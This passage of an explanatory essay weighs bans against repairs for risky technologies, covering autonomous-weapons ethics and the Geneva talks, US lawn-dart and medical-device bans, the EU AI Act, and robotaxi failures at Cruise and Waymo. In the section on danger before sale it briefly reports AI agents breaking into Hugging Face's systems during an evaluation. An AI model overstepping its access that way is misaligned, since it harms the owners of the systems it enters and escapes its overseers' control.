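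He compares two real weapons that attack radars. An operator fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours, looking for any radar over a wide area. If both had the same fault and mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a friendly radar. The damage would still be limited because the Harpy can strike only once, whereas a drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out.

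Scharre's factors include how fast a weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how long people take to stop it. They can be combined into a rough upper limit on the number of wrong strikes by a fleet with a shared fault:

N × min(M, rT)

Here *N* is the number of drones, *M* the number of missiles each one carries, *r* the number of attacks each makes per hour, and *T* the number of hours before anyone can stop them. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. With 100 drones, four missiles each and two attacks an hour, three hours without radio contact could lead to 400 wrong strikes. If operators could recall the drones within 15 minutes, the limit would be 50. If operators had to approve every strike, they could refuse as soon as they noticed something was wrong.

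Like Uber's test cars, identical weapons have the same faults, and an enemy will look for those faults. Scharre compares the danger with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but armies at war have no regulator that can halt the fighting.

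This objection rests on accidents, and the formula shows how to weaken it. An army can give each drone fewer missiles, limit how long it flies or run different software in different parts of the fleet. Scharre recommends teams of people and machines wherever possible. His argument supports such restrictions better than it supports a prohibition, unless a single failure could start a war.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

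Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares autonomous weapons with soldiers, who also commit wrongs. He argues that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has reliably identified its target, and that it does not act out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

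Plenty of evidence shows that soldiers make mistakes. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reports that friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing* adds that the display did not show how fast a plane was rising or falling, although one of the system's engineers had fought for such an indicator, so the crew had to work this out from successive readings during a battle.

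If Arkin is right, anyone who opposes autonomous weapons only because of accidents should eventually support them, since a ban would cause more civilian deaths. But human error doesn't show that machines would do better, and a low rate of ordinary mistakes doesn't rule out the mass failure Scharre describes. Suppose that soldiers would hit ten wrong targets in a campaign, and that the 100 drones would normally hit one. If the drones could also fail together and hit another 400, they would hit more wrong targets on average than the soldiers once the chance of such a failure during the campaign exceeded 2.25 per cent (9 divided by 400).

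In 2015, Arkin called a ban premature. He has been more sympathetic to a moratorium that lasts until the machines can meet the standard. That is reasonable if the objections are thought to be about performance, but it would be hard to show that the machines had met the standard, because a fault that affects a whole fleet may go unnoticed until it causes a failure.

### The responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who should answer for the crime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

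1. An army can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for a choice that they could neither predict nor control, especially if they had warned the army of the risk.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it either, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
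5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

The weakest step concerns the commander. A court could hold an officer responsible for deciding to send out a weapon he knows is unpredictable, much as it holds the owner of a dangerous dog responsible for a bite. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare the weapons with bridges. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be. If engineers meet that standard and the bridge still collapses, there may be nobody to blame, but this doesn't make it wrong to build bridges.

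Much of Sparrow's argument depends on the weapon going wrong, though people often treat it as an objection of principle. His example is a war crime, and a weapon with a perfect record would commit none. It would attack only what its commander sent it to attack, and the commander could answer for that. Sparrow also holds that we owe it even to our enemies to have someone accept responsibility for killing them. That requirement would still apply to a weapon with a perfect record, but a commander could meet it.

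### Dignity and the right reasons

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, presented the argument from dignity to the Human Rights Council. A person deciding whether to kill can recognise the target as a human being with a life to lose, and may be moved to spare them, whereas a machine compares sensor readings with a description. On this view, someone killed by a machine's decision is treated as an object, even if the attack is lawful and the machine makes no mistake.

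The objection that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill applies in much the same way to ordinary weapons. Artillery crews kill people whom nobody has seen, and a soldier who shoots out of hatred hardly respects his victim's dignity. Defenders of the objection can reply that an officer decides on each bombardment, but an officer who launches an autonomous weapon against one ridge for ten minutes has decided almost as much. The objection is therefore more persuasive against weapons that search widely for individual people than against autonomous weapons in general.

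In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes choose wrongly. The second applies even to a machine that always chose correctly, because it still could not act for the right reasons. Two soldiers might kill exactly the same legitimate targets, one because he believes the cause is just and the other without any moral feeling. If it would be better to send the first soldier, something is wrong with sending the second, and so with sending a machine, which resembles him.

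The strongest reply is that a weapon may not act for reasons at all, any more than a bullet does, and the motives that count may be those of the person who launched it. If it were advanced enough to have its own motives, it might also be able to have good ones. Purves and colleagues also hold that other considerations can outweigh the lack of right reasons. If the unfeeling soldier would spare ten civilians whom the conscientious one would kill by mistake, most people would send the unfeeling one. The objection would therefore still apply to a weapon with a perfect safety record, but that record could outweigh it.

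### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, has urged governments since 2015 to agree on limits to autonomous weapons. Its proposal rests on both kinds of objection. The table shows what the ICRC (2026) recommended in March and how much of the case for each part would remain if the weapons never failed.

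| Weapons | ICRC proposal | Main grounds | With a perfect safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose working and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Prohibit | They may hit civilians and soldiers alike | The grounds disappear |
| Those designed or used to target people | Prohibit | Ethics, and the law protecting civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight | The ethical grounds remain |
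| All others, such as those that attack radars | Restrict the targets, duration, scale and area | Keeping the effects within human control | Most of the grounds disappear |

Engineers could take a weapon out of the first category by making it predictable, so this prohibition still allows for repair. The limits on the third category would reduce the same quantities that Scharre worries about.

The ban on targeting people rests on both kinds of objection. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told WGCU that current machines cannot read the signs as a person can. Better machines might be able to, and the ban would then depend on ethical concerns, which the ICRC (2021) describes as the loss of human agency, moral responsibility and human dignity.

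Those concerns do not correspond neatly to a distinction between people and objects. The ICRC would prohibit a weapon that targets infantry but might allow one that destroys a tank with four people inside. A study it co-published in 2020 acknowledged that the same ethical worries could apply to aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people in them. The three men the Patriots killed were all in aircraft. The distinction may still be practical for a treaty, because a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant and a civilian is less likely to be driving it.

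### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked progress towards binding rules at the previous review conference, in 2021. An expert group has since settled on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

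The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead, and Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

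The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an agreement and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the compromise a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee the month before to negotiate an agreement.

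American officials have made an argument like Arkin's in these talks, suggesting in a 2018 working paper that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate. If all the objections were accident-based, this would be a reason to set a performance standard and allow weapons that met it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the 2026 conference, expects the next two years to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the existing laws of war and which they can only regulate. This division favours accident-based objections, because a weapon that never broke those laws would avoid a ban. States that object on principle would have to add new rules to the treaty, as the ICRC wants them to.

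They could also leave the consensus process, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. The United States never joined the resulting Ottawa Convention, but WGCU notes that it gradually stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can therefore influence countries that refuse to join, though its members can also leave. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave the convention. The five governments had come to think that they might need landmines, even though the mines were no safer for civilians than before.

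## How product law chooses between a ban and a repair

Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about which autonomous weapons to prohibit. Legislators long ago passed laws that set criteria for banning ordinary products, such as toys and surgical gloves. Officials who apply these laws must compare a ban with milder remedies and publish their reasons.

### The "no feasible standard" test

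In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household and recreational goods. Section 8 of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, now in the U.S. Code, allows the Commission to ban a product that is on sale, or soon will be, if it finds that:

1. the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury; and
2. "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public from that risk.

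A safety standard is a form of repair because it sets requirements for how a product performs or what warnings it carries. The Commission has to consider such a standard before it can impose a ban. It must also find that the benefits of a ban bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would reduce the risk enough.

These findings amount to a principle that officials should choose the least restrictive measure that adequately protects people. A mild measure that fails to do so does not qualify, however little it costs. The word "adequately" still leaves a lot to judgment. For example, someone has to decide whether a standard that would prevent nine injuries in ten is good enough.

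CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011) does not cover most of the machines discussed so far, because it excludes motor vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and goods that consumers do not normally buy or use. A robot lawnmower would count as a consumer product, but a delivery company's own robots probably would not. A city council could still use the Act's criteria.

### Eighteen years of warnings on lawn darts

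A lawn dart is about a foot long and weighs up to half a pound. Players throw it at a target on the grass, and its metal tip sticks in the ground. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was then responsible for such products, proposed banning all lawn darts. After objections, it settled for a conditional ban. Companies could still sell lawn darts, but only to adults, with warning labels, and not in toy shops.

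Children went on playing with lawn darts. CPSC (1988) estimated that emergency rooms treated 6,100 lawn dart injuries from 1978 to 1986, about 81 per cent in children under 15. Three children, aged 4, 7 and 13, had died. According to findings reprinted in CPSC (2016), about 57 per cent of the injuries were to the head, face, eye or ear, and about 25 people a year were admitted to hospital.

Shops had often broken the rules, but even perfect enforcement would not have prevented the most recent death, which involved no violation. The Commission's technical staff concluded that selling the darts only to adults did not keep children from using them. A label that warns the parent who buys the darts does little to protect a seven-year-old who finds them in the garage.

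In March 1988 the Commission nevertheless asked the industry for better labels and marketing. Commissioner Anne Graham had moved for a ban, but nobody else voted for it. In May the chairman changed his position and the motion passed two to one. The dissenter, Carol Dawson, wanted the "least drastic means" and argued that the Commission had not thoroughly pursued the alternatives. She was right about the newest measures, which were less than three months old. But Graham had the better evidence, because the new measures were stricter versions of measures that had failed for 18 years.

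If injuries ran at the estimated 670 a year throughout the government's long trial of warnings, about 12,000 people went to an emergency room in that time. A country can absorb a loss of that size, but an earlier deadline for the warnings to work would have made it smaller.

Congress passed its own ban on 21 October 1988. The Commission then completed its rule by two votes to none, with Dawson abstaining (CPSC, 1988), and the rule took effect on 19 December. The weight and narrow shaft that make a dart stick in turf also help it pierce a child's skull. The Commission had considered a performance standard to separate dangerous darts from safe ones, but decided it was not feasible.

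The number of injuries alone would not have justified the lawn dart ban. Companies sold 1 to 1.5 million lawn darts a year, and bicycles injure far more children. The Commission also considered that people could get the same enjoyment from other games, and that parents might not see the danger because the tips did not look sharp. The ban covered only darts with elongated tips that land point first, so companies could still sell a blunt version.

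### Narrower bans and a ban that ended

American officials have often banned only the dangerous feature or use of a product. In 2001, CPSC's *Dive Sticks* banned certain rigid sticks that stand upright on the bottom of a pool, because a child who jumped onto one could be badly hurt. Sticks that lie flat do not pose this danger. When Congress banned butyl nitrite, which people were inhaling to get high, it still let companies make and sell the chemical for other commercial purposes.

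A ban can also end when a standard becomes available. CPSC's *Revocation of Regulations Banning Certain Baby-Walkers* (2010) lifted an old ban because a more comprehensive safety standard was replacing it. The section 8 test therefore concerns what engineers can do now, and a correct finding that no standard is feasible may become false years later.

The Commission does not always need injury figures. In the 1970s it banned artificial fireplace embers containing asbestos, although nobody had measured how much asbestos they released into homes. The embers were purely decorative, and manufacturers already had four substitutes. The Commission estimated the total effect on consumer prices at under $25,000. Weak evidence of a grave risk may be enough to justify a ban that costs so little.

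### Medical devices

The FDA has its own power to ban medical devices, but under U.S. Code's *Banned devices* it must first find that a device presents substantial deception or "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". If new labelling could remove the risk, the agency must tell the manufacturer in writing what to change and by when, and it may start a ban if the manufacturer misses the deadline. The regulation in eCFR (1979) therefore refers to a risk that "cannot be, or has not been" corrected by labelling, which in effect allows a ban when the manufacturer has neglected a possible repair as well as when no labelling could fix the problem.

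The test for banning a medical device sets a higher bar for danger than the one for consumer products, because the risk must be substantial as well as unreasonable. But its test of alternatives is weaker. The only remedies it mentions are changes to labelling and, for some devices, to advertising, so the FDA does not formally have to show that a redesign would fail. The agency also does not need proof that anyone has been hurt, according to FDA's *Medical Device Bans*. In practice, it usually handles safety problems with label changes, prominent warnings on packaging or recalls, as MedTech Dive notes.

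Congress gave the FDA the power to ban medical devices in 1976, and only two bans made under it are in effect. In 1983 the FDA banned artificial hair fibres implanted in the scalp, which neither stimulated hair growth nor concealed baldness and could cause serious infections. In December 2016 it banned powdered medical gloves, because the powder can inflame the airways and cause scar tissue to form inside the body, and other gloves protected people equally well. Patients lost almost nothing in either case, so these bans are weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a dangerous device that some people badly needed.

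### The electric-shock device

A third ban raised that harder question. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts gives electric shocks to some patients with severe mental disabilities to stop them from hurting themselves or others. It is the only American institution known to do this, and it makes its own devices. Sentelle (2021) recounts in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* that some patients had blinded themselves or broken bones, and that the centre said conventional treatments were difficult or impossible for some of them.

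*FDA Bans Electrical Stimulation Devices for Aggressive, Self-Injurious Behavior* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the FDA proposed the ban in 2016 and adopted it in March 2020, when it estimated that 45 to 50 patients were involved. The agency listed risks such as burns, depression and worse self-injury. It accepted that shocks could interrupt the behaviour immediately, but found only weak evidence of lasting improvement. The ban did not cover other uses, such as shocks to help people give up smoking.

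In July 2021 a federal appeals court voted two to one to strike down the FDA's ban on shock devices for people with disabilities. Judge Sentelle held that the FDA could ban a device completely but not for a single use, because another statute protects doctors' freedom to use any legally marketed device as they see fit. The court rejected the FDA's argument that the power to impose a total ban should include the power to impose a narrower one. In December it declined to reconsider, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021).

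The ruling may have been a sound reading of the statutes, but it contradicted the least restrictive principle, because the FDA could protect about 50 patients only by taking the devices away from smokers too. Congress fixed this in December 2022 by allowing the agency to ban a device for "one or more intended uses".

The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024. *FDA tries again to ban electrical stimulation devices* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that researchers could still study the devices under the agency's rules for experiments, and that the FDA would consider patients' need for time to change treatment. Nearly 800 people and groups commented, and most supported the ban, according to Mother Jones' *FDA may finally make it illegal to shock autistic kids as punishment* (2026). The agency planned to decide by May 2026 but missed that date and suggested November instead, according to Filter's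 *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*. By early December, more than ten years after its first proposal, it had apparently still not issued a final rule.

A malfunction can give a patient an accidental shock, but most of the harm comes from devices that work as designed. Opponents who call the treatment torture object on principle, so better engineering would not satisfy them. The FDA has to restate that objection in terms of risks and benefits before it can act on it.

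### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses some objections of principle more directly by prohibiting a list of practices outright in Article 5. Employers, for example, may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers had doubted that such software was reliable, but the prohibition would apply even if it were always accurate. Article 5 also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet, and using only someone's personality or profile to predict whether they will commit a crime.

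An official enforcing Article 5 does not have to show that a milder remedy would fail, because the legislators have already made that decision. But some of the prohibitions depend on harm. For example, a manipulative system is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

For most other AI systems, the process begins with correction. If a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules, it must order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. For software, a recall can mean disabling it remotely. If the company does not comply, the authority must take its own provisional measures, which can include a ban. The authority can also demand action over a high-risk system that complies with the rules but still endangers people.

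The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to follow in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. They also agreed to prohibit AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

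### The tests compared

| Question | US consumer products | US medical devices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How great must the risk be? | Unreasonable, with the benefits of a ban in proportion to its costs | Unreasonable and substantial, unless the ground is deception | Decided in advance for listed practices; otherwise a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What about lesser remedies? | No feasible standard would protect people adequately | Labelling cannot correct the risk, or has not | Not considered for listed practices; otherwise correction, withdrawal or recall |
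| Who must show it? | The Commission | The FDA, without needing an actual injury | The authority, though makers of high-risk systems must show before sale that they meet the rules |
| What does a ban cover? | Usually a product with a certain feature | A device or, since 2022, a use of it | Mostly uses |

The American laws put the burden of proof on the government, which suits products that are mostly harmless. The strong precautionary principle would put that burden on the maker. The EU partly does this for high-risk AI, and California does something similar by requiring robotaxi companies to get permits.

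If the council applied the section 8 test to delivery robots, one broken hip would not justify a ban. The council could instead set a performance standard, such as a walking-pace speed limit and a braking test with a dummy pedestrian. But if nobody enforced the speed limit, or if robots that obeyed it kept injuring people, the council would have the kind of evidence that eventually led to the ban on lawn darts.

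### Products that change after sale

Unlike a lawn dart, a robot may receive new software every week after it is sold. This makes repair easier, but it also makes it harder to prove that no repair is feasible, because a company can respond to each failed update by promising another. The FDA's labelling procedure offers a solution. Officials give the company written notice and a deadline, and if the repair has not been made by then, they can act without proving that it is impossible. A robot should have to pass a test by the deadline, since a company can easily release an update that does not work.

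Updates can also make a safe product unsafe after a regulator has approved it. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The agency may require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify people if the device stops working as intended. A company that seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles an older one must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a version later changed under such a plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes could gradually lower the standard.

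These plans work best when engineers know what an update will change. Retraining an AI model can have unintended effects on its behaviour, so a plan for retraining would need to include tests of old abilities and old faults as well as the intended improvement.

The FDA is considering a different approach for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency's August discussion paper would grade risk by how independently a device acts and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Because nobody can test every input, the FDA might examine a device's competence somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

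That exchange is reasonable for a program that drafts notes for a doctor to check, since the doctor can catch and report its mistakes. It is more dangerous for a system that changes a patient's treatment by itself. Monitoring also protects people only if someone acts on the results. The government, for example, had estimates of thousands of lawn dart injuries before it banned the darts.

### Danger before sale

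Section 8 covers only products that someone is distributing or will distribute. A device ban still lets researchers use the device in approved experiments. The AI Act likewise exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions make sense for lawn darts and gloves, which are unlikely to hurt the public while in a laboratory.

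Laws that apply only when a product is sold make less sense for an AI agent that can reach other people's computers during a test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so such a law would have applied too late. Lawmakers could keep the tests of risk and lesser remedies but apply them earlier, for example when a developer gives a capable system access to the internet. The AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a threshold of computing power used in training. That notice can come before release, but it only warns officials and does not by itself stop anything.

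Trying the mildest remedy first is also safe only if people can survive its failure. In 2008, Congress started with bans instead for some phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It permanently banned children's toys containing more than a small concentration of any of three phthalates. For three others, where the danger was less certain, it imposed an interim ban covering child care articles and toys that fit in a child's mouth. It also ordered a panel of experts to study the risks within 18 months of the panel's appointment. The interim ban would last until the Commission issued a final rule.

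The Commission took until 2017 to issue that rule, which lifted the ban on two of the three chemicals and made the ban on the third permanent. The interim ban had kept those two chemicals out of toys for nine years, even though the Commission ultimately decided that they did not need to be banned. Toymakers had other ways to soften plastic in the meantime. A halt that long would be far more damaging for a technology with no substitute, so supporters of such a halt would need to set firmer deadlines for both the experts and the Commission.

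## Robotaxis: recalls, failed fixes and partial bans

A robotaxi company can update the software in its whole fleet within days, so it can try a repair much sooner than Boeing could. The public may learn within weeks whether the repair worked. California has nevertheless restricted robotaxis twice. In 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on other roads.

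### How Cruise lost its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

A careful human driver might not have avoided the first impact, so the dragging was the clearer fault. The software had misread the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to clear the lane after such a crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that a car would stay put. The company estimated that the old software could have caused a crash with a similar risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the crash had been the DMV's only concern,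 it could reasonably have settled for a short suspension and a repair.

But when the DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed its officials the day after the crash ended at the first stop, and the officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had tried to play the whole video for several regulators but had trouble with their internet connection. The staff did not tell the officials about the dragging, although senior people at the company knew of it.

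A robotaxi's logs are often the only evidence of what it detected and why it moved. If a company withholds part of that evidence, officials have less reason to believe anything else the company tells them, including that it has fixed the fault. The DMV therefore had good reason to halt the operator as well as the faulty software.

California's suspension of Cruise's driverless cars had no fixed end, but the company could still test cars with a person at the wheel. Two days after the suspension began, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. In November 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The next month its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service, ending it for good. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and cited the cost of expanding the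 service and growing competition.

### The school-bus repair

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, which signal that traffic must wait. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

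Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo had corrected the software in every affected car by 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. For software, a recall means formally reporting a defect and its remedy. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

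The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would do so. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By 5 December the district knew of 20 violations. Waymo received the 20th citation after saying it had fixed the fault, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

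Another Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus at about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

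The November repair had dealt with one reason a robotaxi might pass a school bus, but this time the cause was a remote worker's mistake, which better predictions of the bus's movements would not have prevented. The school district's proposed restriction would have prevented the incident whatever its cause, though the company would have lost a few hours' business a day in one city. The main advantage of a restriction over a repair is that it works even if engineers have not found every cause.

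On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later violations. Most of the incidents it identified happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Outsiders cannot check the trend because NHTSA has marked the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

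The repair may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before every car had the new software. If NHTSA's count covers another 27 weeks after that, 60 per cent of the violations would fall in the later period even if the repair had halved the weekly number. But the repair failed to achieve Waymo's aim of ending the violations.

### Back into the closed lanes

Waymo started offering freeway rides in 2025. In April 2026 its cars began driving into roadworks.

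| Dates in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Passed ramp-closure signs and entered work zones in Phoenix, in six incidents | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo halted freeway driving the next day, and began resuming it on 25 June with new software |
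| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes, in eight incidents | Waymo made changes on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Waymo added restrictions, and the DMV banned it from freeways on 11 November |

The spring incidents had at least two causes, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. Some cars failed to recognise the work zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June software addressed both problems and slowed cars when they detected that they might be in a work zone. The filing of 19 November, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), covers the autumn incidents.

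The DMV's order bars Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, for passenger service or testing. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. It also cited a robotaxi that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The company also halted freeway rides in other states. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that its service on surface streets continued, with more than half a million trips a week.

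The freeway ban restricts only where one company, Waymo, may operate. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, and the DMV will then review the evidence. This condition addresses the danger itself, but the DMV has not announced a test or a passing score, and "other roadway situations" could cover almost anything. A company that has to guess what will satisfy the agency might spend its time on the wrong repair.

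Waymo pointed out that the recent work-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence of safety. After eleven entries into work zones without a collision, the chance of a collision on each entry could still be as high as about one in four, at 95 per cent confidence. The DMV was right not to wait for a collision before acting.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of the month Waymo was still working on the final remedy and was keeping its vehicles off freeways in the interim. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a robotaxi correctly stopped for an officer, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of him, and it drove on without permission and collided with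 another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November and knew of no other collision from this fault.

### Three quick fixes

Before the autumn incidents, *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, by the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman, had already listed three problems that returned after Waymo kept operating with a quick fix. These were the buses, the work zones and flooded roads. On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi detected deep water on a 40-mph road, slowed down and drove in. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from times and places with a high risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

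Koopman reasonably asks why anyone should expect the next quick fix to work. But three failures do not give a failure rate without the total number of fixes, which is hard to know because fixes that work rarely make the news. Three failures would be 30 per cent of ten fixes but only 3 per cent of 100. Waymo could answer him by publishing a list of all its safety fixes and what happened after each one.

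His criticism also applies to narrow restrictions. To keep a car out of floods or roadworks, a company must know where they are at that moment, and it will sometimes be wrong. A ban on all freeways stops many harmless trips, but because freeways don't move, it doesn't depend on the ability that had just failed.

### A safer average and an unacceptable fault

Waymo says that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025 the figure was 91 per cent for crashes with serious injuries, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, which also reports that analyses by the technology publications Ars Technica and Understanding AI supported the company's claim to be safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's analysis of federal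 data found a falling crash rate per mile. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road.

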